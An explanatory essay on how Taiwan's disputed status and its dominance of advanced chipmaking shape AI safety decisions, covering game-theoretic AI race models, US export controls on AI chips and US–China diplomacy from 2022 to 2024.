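# How Geopolitics and the Status of Taiwan Shape Decisions about AI Safety

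## Taiwan's disputed status, AI chips and the decisions at stake

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether through misuse, malfunction or its developers losing control of it. Much of that work is technical and happens inside AI companies. But companies and governments also decide which systems to build, who may use them and how fast to move. They make these decisions amid a rivalry between the United States and China, the two leading AI powers. Taiwan is near the centre of that rivalry. China claims the island and has not ruled out taking it by force, while the United States sells it weapons. Taiwan also makes about nine in ten of the world's most advanced chips, the kind that frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time) need.

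### Taiwan's status

Taiwan, formally the Republic of China (ROC), has 23.3 million people and elects its own president and legislature. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Taiwan* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, its present position dates from 1949. The ROC began in 1912 as the government of mainland China and took over Taiwan from Japan in 1945. It then lost a civil war to the Communist Party, which founded the People's Republic of China (PRC) in Beijing, and the ROC government retreated to the island. The Kuomintang (KMT), its ruling party, kept Taiwan under martial law until 1987. Voters first chose their president directly in 1996, and since 2000 the presidency has passed peacefully between the two main parties three times.

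Beijing's "one-China principle" holds that there is one China, that Taiwan is an inalienable part of it, and that the PRC is its only legal government (Congressional Research Service, *The U.S. "One-China" Policy and Taiwan*, 2025). Xi Jinping, the PRC's leader, says he wants to bring the island under Beijing's rule peacefully but will not rule out force. The PRC has never governed Taiwan, but it can cite documents to support its claim. In the Cairo Declaration of 1943, the leaders of the United States, Britain and the ROC agreed that Japan should return Taiwan to the ROC. In 1971 the UN General Assembly gave China's seat to the PRC, which regards itself as the ROC's successor. Critics reply that the vote settled who represents China at the UN but did not address who owns Taiwan.

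Taiwan's political parties disagree about the island's future. President Lai Ching-te, of the Democratic Progressive Party, says Taiwan is a sovereign country and warns of annexation. The KMT, now in opposition, wants to lower tensions by engaging with Beijing and remains open to eventual unification with a democratic mainland.

The American "one-China policy" commits Washington to much less than Beijing's similarly named principle. When the United States switched diplomatic recognition on January 1, 1979, it accepted the PRC as the sole legal government of China. It "acknowledges" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China, without endorsing it. The United States takes no position on who holds sovereignty over Taiwan and, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, regards the island's ultimate status as undetermined. Successive administrations have asked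 only that the two sides settle the matter peacefully. Washington deals with Taipei through the American Institute in Taiwan, a nonprofit corporation that does most of what an embassy does.

Congress wrote the practical commitments into the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979. The act requires the United States to make available the weapons that Taiwan needs to defend itself, and to maintain its own capacity to resist force or coercion against the island. It also treats any attempt to decide Taiwan's future by other than peaceful means, including boycotts and embargoes, as a matter of "grave concern". The United States had promised to fight for Taiwan in a defence treaty with the ROC, which it ended in 1980, and the act did not replace that promise. The resulting practice of not saying whether the United States would fight for Taiwan is called strategic ambiguity. Its defenders argue that it restrains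 both Beijing, which has to allow for American intervention, and Taipei, which can't count on American help if it provokes a war.

Arms sales are similarly ambiguous. In a 1982 communiqué with Beijing, the Reagan administration said it intended to reduce them gradually. That year Reagan also had officials assure Taiwan that he had not agreed to set an end date for the sales or to consult Beijing before making them. American officials still cite both the communiqué and the assurances as guides to policy, which gives a president plenty of room to favor either one. During his May 2026 visit to Beijing, Donald Trump told an interviewer, "I'm not looking to have somebody go independent", and added that he did not want to travel 9,500 miles to fight a war. A month later his secretary of state, Marco Rubio, told Congress that policy on Taiwan was not changing.

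Diplomats pay close attention to the verb the United States uses about Taiwan independence. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, China's state news agency Xinhua reported that Trump had said the United States "does not support" it, according to Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* (2026). This long-standing American formula means that Taipei should expect no help towards formal independence, but it is compatible with having no view on sovereignty. Beijing has sought the stronger verb "opposes" because Washington would then be taking a side, ruling out independence in advance while leaving unification open, and Beijing could quote the phrase whenever it put pressure on Taipei.

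### From a chip design to a data centre

Developers train a frontier model by running many thousands of specialised processors together for weeks or months. The computing power available for training and running AI, called compute, therefore depends on a supply of leading-edge chips, which are made with the most advanced manufacturing processes.

Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips, designs them but owns no chip factories. It sends its design files to a foundry, a manufacturer that makes chips for other firms. For nearly all leading AI chips, that foundry is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), where machines build up the circuits layer by layer on silicon discs. Much of that machinery comes from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States, so Taiwan also depends on other countries.

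The finished piece of silicon must be packaged before it can do useful work. A manufacturer mounts the processor next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which feed it data quickly enough to keep it busy, and wires the parts together. South Korea leads in this kind of memory, as Tung (2026), Taiwan's representative in Singapore, acknowledges in *Taiwan at the Core*. TSMC does much of the packaging itself, and other Taiwanese firms, such as Advanced Semiconductor Engineering, also package chips.

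Taiwanese companies such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron then assemble most of the world's AI servers, according to the technology news site Tom's Hardware. Some of this work takes place in Mexico, close to American customers. A typical server holds eight AI processors, which cost around $50,000 each, and the largest systems combine 72 in one rack. The buyer, usually a cloud company or an AI developer, installs the machines in a data centre and connects them to power, cooling and one another.

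An AI company that stops relying on Nvidia can still depend on Taiwan. OpenAI designed its first in-house chip, Jalapeño, with the American firm Broadcom but turned to Taiwan's TSMC to make it, as the Council on Foreign Relations notes in *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*. Nvidia's newest platform, Vera Rubin, relies on 150 suppliers and partners on the island.

Estimates of Taiwan's share differ because people count different things. About 90% of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Taiwan Trade and Economic Relations* (2026), but the report does not define "advanced", so the figure is best treated as approximate. *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry* (Klingler-Vidra, 2026) puts the share of TSMC alone at more than 90%. Shares of the whole foundry business are lower because they include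 the older, simpler chips used in cars and appliances. The research firm TrendForce put TSMC's share of foundry revenue at a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026 (reported by Focus Taiwan), and Tung puts Taiwan's total share at over 78%. The 90% figure is the relevant one for AI, though TSMC now makes some of its chips outside Taiwan. The company has invested in three plants in Arizona and in 2025 committed another $100 billion there. The Council on Foreign Relations doubts that these plants will make a meaningful difference before the AI competition reaches a decisive stage, because of shortages of labour and water.

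Trade statistics also show this dependence. The United States imported $215 billion of goods from Taiwan in the first nine months of 2026, already more than the $201 billion for all of 2025 (Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, *U.S. Imports of Goods by Customs Basis from Taiwan*, FRED, 2026). These totals cover all goods, so AI hardware's share has to be estimated. *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026), by the Federal Reserve economists de Soyres, Haag and colleagues, counts three customs categories as AI hardware: servers, the boards inside them, and parts such as graphics cards. Trade between Taiwan and the United States in those categories was roughly $13 billion in July 2025, when American imports of all goods from Taiwan were about $17 billion a month. If the same proportion, about three quarters, held through 2026, AI hardware made up roughly $160 billion of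 the nine-month total. This estimate is rough because it extrapolates from a single month and the three categories include some ordinary computer equipment.

Taiwan's exports to the United States reached a record $32.9 billion in October 2026, 34% of its total exports that month, according to finance ministry figures in a Chinese-language news report, *AI需求帶動科技產品出口 台灣10月貿易總額創歷史新高* (何, 2026). Electronics of all kinds made up 83% of Taiwan's exports to the world.

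Direct imports from Taiwan understate American dependence in one respect, because Mexican plants put Taiwanese parts in servers and export them to the United States as Mexican goods. Taiwan stands out less in a broader count that includes power, cooling and networking equipment. *Much more than microchips* (Horwich, 2026) describes Minneapolis Fed research that found $379 billion of AI-related American imports in 2025, with about a quarter from Taiwan and another quarter from Mexico. But data centre operators can replace a supplier of cooling units far more easily than they can replace TSMC.

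American tariff policy has adjusted to this fact. In January 2026, the Trump administration put a 25% duty on some advanced chips but exempted those imported for American data centres. Hsiao (2026) reported in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports...* that, as a result, $143 billion of computer processing units from all countries entered the United States almost free of the duty in the first half of the year.

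Marciniak (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* that a supply chain this narrow gives power to whoever can interrupt it, including states without military superiority. The United States already uses that power through export controls, which are government rules that require a licence to send goods, software or technology abroad. Since 2020, American controls have barred any firm that uses American technology, including TSMC, from making certain chips for some Chinese companies. Despite these controls, Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, reportedly obtained processors from TSMC through proxies, according to reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. Taiwan also needs American buyers. De Soyres and colleagues estimate that its AI-related exports to the United States equalled about 14% of its GDP in the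 second quarter of 2025.

Beijing's claim to Taiwan is decades older than the AI industry, so it would be a mistake to attribute it to chips. The Council on Foreign Relations also reports that Chinese regulators are considering banning Chinese companies from using foreign foundries, which would be odd if the government planned to capture one. AI has raised the stakes mainly for Washington, since a war could cut off the chips that American developers need. Some in Taiwan hope that this dependence will deter an attack, an idea known as the "silicon shield".

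### The decisions and the claim

A safety-relevant AI decision is a choice to train, release, restrict, withdraw, arm or slow an AI system that changes the risk of serious harm. OpenAI made one in February 2019, when it withheld the full version of its text generator GPT-2 for fear of misuse, and another that November, when it released the full version. Internal technical safety measures are the steps a developer takes to make its own systems safe, such as alignment training (training a model to behave as its developers intend), testing, safeguards and monitoring. For example, a developer might train a model to refuse to help anyone make a pathogen, then pay testers to try to get round the refusal. These measures change how a system behaves, while safety-relevant decisions determine whether it exists, who has it and what they may do with it.

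Politics enters such decisions in five ways:

- Chip supply: export controls, tariffs or a war can change how much compute a developer has, and so what it can train and when.
- Race pressure: a developer or a government may cut safety effort for fear that a rival will get ahead.
- Government orders: a state can tell a company to withhold a model, to release it or to hand it to the armed forces.
- Fear of attack: a state that expects a preventive attack, one meant to stop it from gaining a future advantage, may slow its AI projects, hide them or hurry them.
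- Agreements made or blocked: rival governments can accept common limits on AI, or a quarrel over something else can stop them from talking.

Taiwan is the most likely subject of a quarrel between the United States and China. Chinese state media reported that at the May 2026 summit in Beijing, Xi called Taiwan the most important issue between the two countries and warned Trump of conflict if Washington mishandled it. The two governments also agreed that month that AI safety measures are important.

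The claim to test is that political factors like these can matter as much to AI safety as the technical measures developers take. Because the claim is only that they can, a few well-documented cases would be enough to support it. The comparison is harder to establish because it requires a common scale. The natural one is the change in the risk of serious harm, which nobody knows how to measure. Outsiders can observe whether politics altered a decision and by how much, including how many people gained or lost access to a model, how many months a release moved, and which safeguards were removed.

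The best evidence that geopolitics shaped a developer's decision would be a case where the decision changed after an event such as a government order or a rival's launch, while the model and its test results stayed the same. Records showing that the developer had planned something else would strengthen this evidence. Public statements are weaker evidence, because a company that wants to release a product or avoid regulation has reason to mention China whether or not China affected its choice.

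The claim would be weaker if decisions closely followed test results whatever the political climate, or if political shocks changed which company or country built a system without changing how dangerous it was. It would also be weaker if governments won a delay but the risk stayed the same because nobody had a technical measure to work on in that time.

Some cases will be both political and technical. If a developer skips a month of testing because a competitor is about to launch, a political cause has weakened a technical measure. Such a case supports the claim that politics matters, but only because the testing was useful.

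## The first models of rivalry and AI safety, 2013–2021

A developer may fear an accident as much as anyone but still cut its testing short because it expects to lose to a competitor otherwise, and the competitor may reason the same way. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), three researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, studied this situation in *Racing to the Precipice*. They used game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to examine how much safety each team would give up and what would make it give up less.

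### The 2013 model

Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, under these rules:

- Each team has a capability, c, which reflects its talent, money and other resources. It lies somewhere between 0 and a maximum, μ, and every value is equally likely.
- Each team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions cost speed, so a team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.
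- The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference, because they never finish.
- A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival.

At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who builds the AI, and at 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) treats the values in between as proportions, so at 0.4 a team regards a rival's success as 40% as bad as a disaster.

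The model's results depend mostly on the assumption that each additional bit of safety slows a developer by the same amount. Some precautions also make a product more useful, and a developer has no competitive reason to skip those, so the model applies only to the others.

### Two teams that know each other's capability

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the laggard can win only by making up the gap with fewer precautions, so its own safety has to be just below s − Δ. Winning is therefore worth just under s − Δ to the laggard. Losing is worth (1 − e)s, the value it places on the leader's victory multiplied by the chance that the leader's AI is safe. The laggard has no reason to undercut the leader as long as

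(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

If the leader's safety were above Δ/e, its lead divided by enmity, the laggard would cut its own safety to get in front. The leader would have to respond, and both would keep cutting until the leader reached Δ/e. Below that level, the leader could add precautions and still win. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, capped at 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team could do better by changing only its own choice. The laggard's safety is then (1 − e)Δ/e, which brings its score level with the leader's. The laggard narrowly loses, but it is close enough to stop the leader from being more careful.

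If the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, so there is an 80% chance of disaster. The laggard gets nothing from losing and is willing to abandon every precaution, so the leader can stay ahead only if its safety is no higher than its lead. If enmity is 0.4 instead, the leader's safety rises to 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, and the chance of disaster falls to 50%. The laggard could still overtake by dropping its safety just below 0.3, but that would be worth slightly less than 0.3 to it, and losing is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. If enmity fell to 0.2 or lower, the leader would take every precaution.

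In this example, the risk fell by 30 percentage points because the teams minded losing less, although neither had learned anything about engineering. A technical advance that halved the risk at the same level of safety effort would, with enmity still at 1, cut the chance of disaster from 80% to 40%. This comparison is only an illustration with invented numbers, and Armstrong and colleagues do not make it. It shows that a political change and a technical one could have effects of similar size, but it does not show that they do.

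The two changes also interact. With enmity already at 0.4, the same advance would cut the risk of disaster from 50% to 25% if the teams kept up their precautions, but under the model's rules they would not. A team that takes no precautions now has an even chance of avoiding disaster, so cutting corners is less dangerous and the laggard races harder. In the new equilibrium, the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 40%. Competition thus cancels 15 of the 25 percentage points by which the advance should have cut the risk. The loss would be smaller if the advance helped only careful teams.

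Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust between nations, sharing technology, merging projects and agreeing on common aims. Bova and colleagues study a more specific proposal, the windfall clause, under which AI firms promise to donate a large share of any enormous future profits to good causes. Losing firms would then have less to fear, because the winner would keep less of its profits. If the firms valued the donations as highly as their own profits, a pledge of 60% would reduce an enmity of 1 to 0.4. If they valued the donations less, they would need to pledge more to get the same reduction.

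Bova and colleagues find that firms would often gain by joining such a clause, provided that all their competitors joined too. They acknowledge the worry that a firm with transformative AI might be powerful enough to break its promise. That worry is greater between states, which have no court above them. States also have enmities unrelated to AI. If a territorial dispute, such as the one over Taiwan, made each government more afraid of the other winning the AI race, it would raise e and therefore the risk, even if the AI systems and the engineers' skill stayed the same.

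### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that don't know even their own. The second case is plausible because a company may know exactly how many researchers and chips it has without knowing how hard the problem is. The table uses the paper's formulas to give the average chance of disaster when two teams compete.

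| | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, maximum capability 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, maximum capability 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in both rows and throughout the model. The paper calls this an information hazard, a case where knowing more does harm. Knowing a rival's capability as well as one's own can raise or lower the risk. A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks if it is weak, but a weak team wins only when the other is weak too. When both capabilities are public, the leader cuts safety whenever the laggard is close behind, even if both are strong. If capability varies widely, a close race is more likely than a race between two weak teams, so openness is more dangerous than private knowledge. When enmity is low and capability varies little, openness is safer than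 private knowledge.

The paper warns that secrecy gets in the way of the trust teams need to reach an agreement, so its result is not a general case for secrecy. The model also leaves out the possibility that rivals who know how their progress compares might agree to slow down together.

Adding teams usually raises the risk. When all teams know each other's capability, and enmity and maximum capability are both set to 1, the average risk is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. Adding teams can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal, because the winner of a larger field is less likely to have low capability.

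### States and the role of luck

In the 2013 model, the team with the higher score always wins, but research is less predictable. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adapts the model to two states and adds luck. A quantity called decisiveness, m, determines how much a lead in performance improves a state's chance of winning. When m is 1, a state that is ahead by 0.2 after accounting for its precautions wins 55% of the time. When m is 10, it wins 88% of the time. As m grows without limit, luck disappears and the leader's safety again equals its lead divided by enmity, as in the 2013 model.

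More decisive races are usually more dangerous because cutting corners on safety does more to improve a state's chance of winning. In the main simulation, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge when decisiveness (m) is above about 6 and safer when it is below. In less decisive races, two closely matched states gain little by skimping on safety because luck may still decide the race, and a state that can see it is far behind has little reason to gamble. The 2013 warning about information therefore applies to races in which a small lead decides the outcome.

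Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner's precautions count. This is more realistic for AI, where companies in second and third place also release systems. The risk goes up, partly because the eventual loser tends to be the less careful state, and partly because each state gets only some of the benefit of its own care. In another extension, they assume that democracies mind a disaster more than autocracies do. A democracy racing against an autocracy then takes fewer precautions than it would against another democracy. They base this assumption on evidence that democracies take more care to limit casualties in war, which may not carry over to AI.

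Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with Cold War history. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were mass-producing missiles, but offered no proof. The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States began a rapid build-up. By 1961 American officials had learned that the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The build-up continued anyway, to more than 1,000 by 1965. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that credible information about Soviet capabilities might have prevented the build-up. They use Sputnik, the first satellite, as an example of openness having the opposite effect. When the Soviet Union launched it in October 1957, the United States saw that it had a close rival and sped up its own programme.

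These cases make the mechanism plausible but are a weak test of it. The authors picked them to illustrate the model and concede that decisiveness is hard to measure. They also note that the space race was less risky overall than many other technology races.

The danger of an AI race depends a lot on how decisive governments think it is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect governments to treat a race as decisive when they think progress will be quick and certain. They warned in 2023 that hype about language models could raise the risk needlessly, since experts thought transformative AI was still decades away. By the same reasoning, someone who now expects it within a few years should consider the AI race more dangerous.

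A bigger lead also may not always make a race safer, although the 2013 formula implies that it does. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model by Stafford and others in which a wider gap lowers the risk between mild rivals but raises it between bitter ones. *Safety Not Guaranteed* studies when states deploy a technology before they have learned to make it safe. It finds that the laggard waits to use the risky technology until it has caught up if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable. A government that wants to stay ahead for the sake of safety therefore has to consider how its rival will react to being behind.

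### Races among many developers

In the models so far, each side calculates its best move. In *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), developers instead copy whoever is doing well. In the simulations, 100 developers race in pairs through a fixed number of rounds. Each round brings some income, and finishing first brings a large prize. Safe developers pay for precautions and move more slowly than unsafe ones, who risk a setback that wipes out their gains. Conditionally safe developers begin with precautions and then copy what their opponent did in the previous round.

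When the race is short and the prize far outweighs the income along the way, whether safe or unsafe conduct spreads depends on the risk of a setback and on v, the speed of unsafe developers relative to safe ones. Safe conduct spreads if the risk is above 1 − 1/(3v). Developers would be better off if everyone were safe whenever the risk is above a lower threshold, 1 − 1/v. If skipping precautions makes a team 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are about 78% and 33%. Between these thresholds, in what the paper calls the dilemma zone, unsafe conduct takes over even though it leaves developers worse off on average. The paper makes a case for regulation in this zone. Below 33%, it finds that unsafe conduct gives the better collective result and that safety rules would do harm.

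In that last finding, "better" refers to the average payoff of the developers in the race, which doesn't count harm to the rest of society. A start-up may accept a 30% chance of a setback even if that risk is completely unacceptable to the people living with its product.

Detection has little effect in a short race. An inspector who catches an unsafe developer takes away its income for that round, which is tiny compared with the prize, and neither threshold depends on the chance of being caught. In a long race the income from each round matters more, so a good chance of detection keeps most developers working safely. When the risk is low, it can also discourage fast work that would have benefited them. An inspection regime for a short race would presumably need a penalty large enough to threaten the prize.

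When more than two developers compete in each race, the dilemma zone grows, and in short races the zone in which safe conduct spreads without intervention disappears. This is because more competitors make it more likely that one of them will cut corners and win. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020), however, found that unsafe conduct became less common under almost all conditions when a few developers had far more connections than the others. The paper suggests that regulators could shift a whole industry by concentrating on a small number of influential firms.

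Imitation reasonably describes how companies behave when they watch each other's releases. It describes the United States and China less well, because two governments are too few to form a population in which successful habits spread. Research on race models has continued. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives its main finding in its title. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) examines when firms facing a shared danger would stop, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead states to a moratorium.

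### Talk of a race

By 2017, politicians were describing AI as a contest between nations. Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would be "the ruler of the world", and China announced that it intended to lead by 2030. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished the dangers of an actual race from those of describing AI as a race. They warned that these dangers could include corner-cutting on safety and a greater risk of conflict, and wanted researchers to describe AI development in ways that would encourage collaboration.

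Their concern fits the models quite well. Teams respond to what they believe about a rival's strength and intentions, and talk can change those beliefs. Officials raise enmity if they keep saying that second place means subjugation, and they shrink the perceived lead if they say that the rival is only months behind. The missile build-up of the late 1950s began with belief in a Soviet advantage that did not exist. Chatham House, a British think tank, also argued in 2023 that governments in a racing posture might sidestep ethical principles altogether if they thought gaining an advantage was urgent enough.

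The reply is that the incentives exist whether or not anyone mentions a race. Bova and colleagues accept the concern and mostly write "competition" instead of "race", but the payoffs in their equations are the same under either name. A company that expects huge profits from being first has a reason to hurry even if no politician talks about a race. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh do not dispute this, and say that the rhetoric also reflects real changes, such as companies competing for a small pool of researchers.

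The two positions are compatible, since talk of a race can make an existing one worse and banning the word would not end it. Separating the two effects would require a case in which the rhetoric changed but the prize and the rivals' capabilities did not, and race models cannot provide one.

### Taiwan's foundries enter the discussion

All these models represent capability as an abstract number. *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Hwang, 2018) examines one component of capability, computing power. Hwang, then a research affiliate at the MIT Media Lab, complained that writers on AI policy treated computing power merely as something that had grown and made AI possible, and rarely asked where the chips came from.

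Many chips came from Taiwan. TSMC had 59% of the world foundry market in 2016, and another Taiwanese firm, United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC), had 9%. China's largest foundry, SMIC, had 6%. Nvidia already relied on TSMC to make many of its high-performance graphics processors, the main chips for machine learning. The US share of the world's chip manufacturing capacity had fallen from 42% in 1980 to 16% in 2007.

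Hwang argued that governments compete over what they can control. Research, software and skills are hard to control because researchers publish their findings, anyone can download the main software tools, and the number of people with the right skills keeps growing. Chip factories are easier to control because they are few and impossible to hide, and a single advanced plant could cost $20 billion. He concluded that countries competing over machine learning would largely compete over the supply of computing power. He also thought that, because governments could control hardware, it offered them a practical way to influence the safety and social effects of AI.

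The United States and China were already competing over chips. In 2015 the Obama administration restricted sales of advanced processors to Chinese supercomputing sites. Washington also blocked several Chinese attempts to buy chip companies, including the American firm Lattice Semiconductor in 2017. Hwang expected Taiwan's trade and foreign investment policies to matter more to both countries as such purchases became harder. Chinese firms were also hiring senior people from Taiwan's chip industry. TSMC's chairman, Morris Chang, feared a "one way road" on which talent would leave and not return.

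Hwang's forecast has held up well, though he treated Taiwan mainly as a question of trade, investment and industrial policy. He was more cautious about how long control over chips would remain a way to influence AI development. New methods might let developers train AI with less computing power, and a country worried about losing access to chips would have a strong reason to find such methods or build its own chip industry.

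His argument also complicates the 2013 formula, in which teams cannot change each other's capability. A government that denies chips to its rival can lengthen its own lead, which should allow it to be more careful. But the rival may see this as a hostile act. If the lead grows from 0.2 to 0.3 while enmity rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the leader's safety stays at 0.5 and the chance of disaster at 50%.

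## Taiwan crises, chip controls and the first US–China talks on AI, 2022–2024

In August 2022 a crisis over Taiwan closed many of the channels through which the United States and China might have discussed the dangers of an AI race. Two months later the United States tried to lengthen its lead in AI by cutting off Chinese buyers from the best AI chips. By the end of 2024 the two governments had reopened most of those channels, held one official meeting on AI and agreed, in one sentence, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

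### Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, August 2022

Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, travelled to Taipei in early August 2022. *China cuts off vital U.S. contacts over Pelosi Taiwan visit* (Knickmeyer, Rising and Miller, 2022) described her as the highest-ranking American official to go there in 25 years. China responded with live-fire exercises around the island and sent missiles over it. On August 5, its Ministry of Foreign Affairs cancelled US–China talks between regional commanders, talks on defence policy and meetings on safety at sea. It also suspended cooperation with Washington on climate change, drugs, cross-border crime, criminal legal assistance and the return of illegal immigrants (*The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures*, 2022).

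The ministry said it acted because Pelosi had gone to Taiwan despite China's strong objections, and a Chinese diplomat in Washington said the visit had infringed China's sovereignty. The White House called the decision "irresponsible" and insisted that its policy on Taiwan had not changed. Some military contacts stayed open, as did economic and trade talks. Knickmeyer and colleagues point out that China hoped to get American tariffs lifted in those talks.

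Making progress on one subject depend on another in this way is called issue linkage. It lets a government that cares strongly about Taiwan penalize American actions there by withholding cooperation that Washington wants on something else. A government loses least by withholding cooperation on subjects that the other side cares about more, which probably explains why China stopped the climate talks and kept the trade talks. This is awkward for AI safety, because if one government is much more worried about AI than the other, talks on AI are a natural choice for the less worried government to withhold.

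The United States and China had no official AI talks to cancel in 2022, but their military channels still mattered because commanders would need them if an autonomous drone or a faulty automated warning caused a clash near Taiwan. Climate talks restarted after Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Bali that November, but military talks remained suspended for 15 months in total. Other disputes helped prolong the suspension, including a Chinese balloon that crossed the United States in February 2023 and American sanctions on China's defence minister.

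### How the chip controls work

On October 7, 2022, the US Commerce Department began requiring licences for sales of advanced AI chips to China, and it planned to refuse most applications. The department said China's armed forces could use the chips to design weapons and speed up military decisions, and the Chinese state could use them for surveillance. It didn't mention buying time to make AI safe. Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had said in a speech that staying a couple of generations ahead in chips was no longer enough and that the United States needed "as large of a lead as possible".

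A chip needed a licence if its performance score was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The score is the number of operations the chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on.

Nvidia's A100, at the time a standard chip for training large models, performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Its score is 312 × 16 = 4,992, and it exchanges data at 600 gigabytes per second, so it needed a licence. By November 2022, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, a version of the A100 with the same processing speed that exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. A slower link slows training, because thousands of chips constantly exchange results, but engineers can reduce the delay by arranging the work so that the chips exchange less data. The Chinese developer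 DeepSeek did this when it trained V3, a model released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, newer chips that Nvidia had slowed down in the same way.

In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the data-exchange threshold, so the A800's score alone was enough to require a licence. The department also added a test based on density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, to prevent buyers from getting the same computing power by combining many small chips. The rule also covered any chip with a score of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

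Nvidia then designed the H20, which performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second on a chip of 814 square millimetres. This gives it a score of 2,368 and a density of 2.9, both just below the new limits.

| Nvidia chip | Score | Data exchange (GB/s) | Density | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No licence | Licence needed |
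| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No licence | No licence |

The H20 has about 15% of the 16-bit speed of the H100, the leading AI chip of the time, so it is a poor choice for training. But the rule set no limit on memory speed, and the H20's memory is faster than the H100's, which makes the H20 good at running trained models.

TSMC makes all these chips in Taiwan, and an ordinary American export rule would not apply to shipments from Taiwan to China. The Commerce Department restricts these shipments through the foreign direct product rule, which extends American export law to a foreign-made item if its maker used certain American technology or software, or equipment derived from them, and if the item meets the thresholds and is bound for China. TSMC cannot practically avoid the rule because it relies on machines from the American firms Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, and its customers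 design their chips with American software. A manufacturer that broke the rule could lose access to both the machines and the software.

The rule also covers chips that Chinese companies design for themselves. In October 2022 TSMC reportedly stopped production for Biren, a Shanghai designer of AI chips, while it worked out whether Biren's products crossed the thresholds. Complying with such rules can cost TSMC revenue. When an earlier version, aimed at Huawei, took effect in September 2020, China's share of TSMC's revenue fell from 22% in one quarter to 6% in the next. Enforcement is harder when a customer lies about who will use a chip, as Huawei reportedly did by using proxies. In November 2024, after a TSMC-made part turned up in a Huawei AI processor, the Commerce Department reportedly ordered TSMC to stop shipping advanced AI chips to Chinese customers.

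China could respond by making its own chips, so the controls also cover manufacturing equipment. From October 2022, American firms needed a licence to equip Chinese factories that made advanced memory or processors of the 14- or 16-nanometre generation or better. American citizens needed one to work on such chips there. The United States persuaded the Netherlands and Japan, the other main equipment suppliers, to add their own restrictions in 2023. The rules also affected TSMC, which needed American permission to keep equipping its factory in Nanjing.

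The Commerce Department made the last big revision of the period on December 2, 2024. It restricted high-bandwidth memory, added 140 companies to its trade blacklist, and extended the foreign direct product rule to more manufacturing equipment. Equipment from Japan and the Netherlands was exempt because those governments had their own controls, but equipment from Taiwan was not.

### From Woodside to Geneva

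Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, on November 15, 2023, a month after the Commerce Department tightened the chip thresholds. They agreed to restart the three sets of military talks that China had cancelled over Pelosi's visit and to begin government talks on AI. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), the AI talks were meant to address the risks of advanced systems. Biden told Xi that the United States would keep its technology from being used against its own security without unduly limiting trade.

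The Chinese account gives much more space to grievances. *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists AI among the two countries' common interests but says Xi called Taiwan the most important and sensitive issue between them. Xi asked the United States to stop arming the island and to support "peaceful reunification", and said that export controls deprived the Chinese people of their right to development. Neither account makes the AI talks conditional on these demands, though the Chinese one says that military talks would resume "on the basis of equality and respect".

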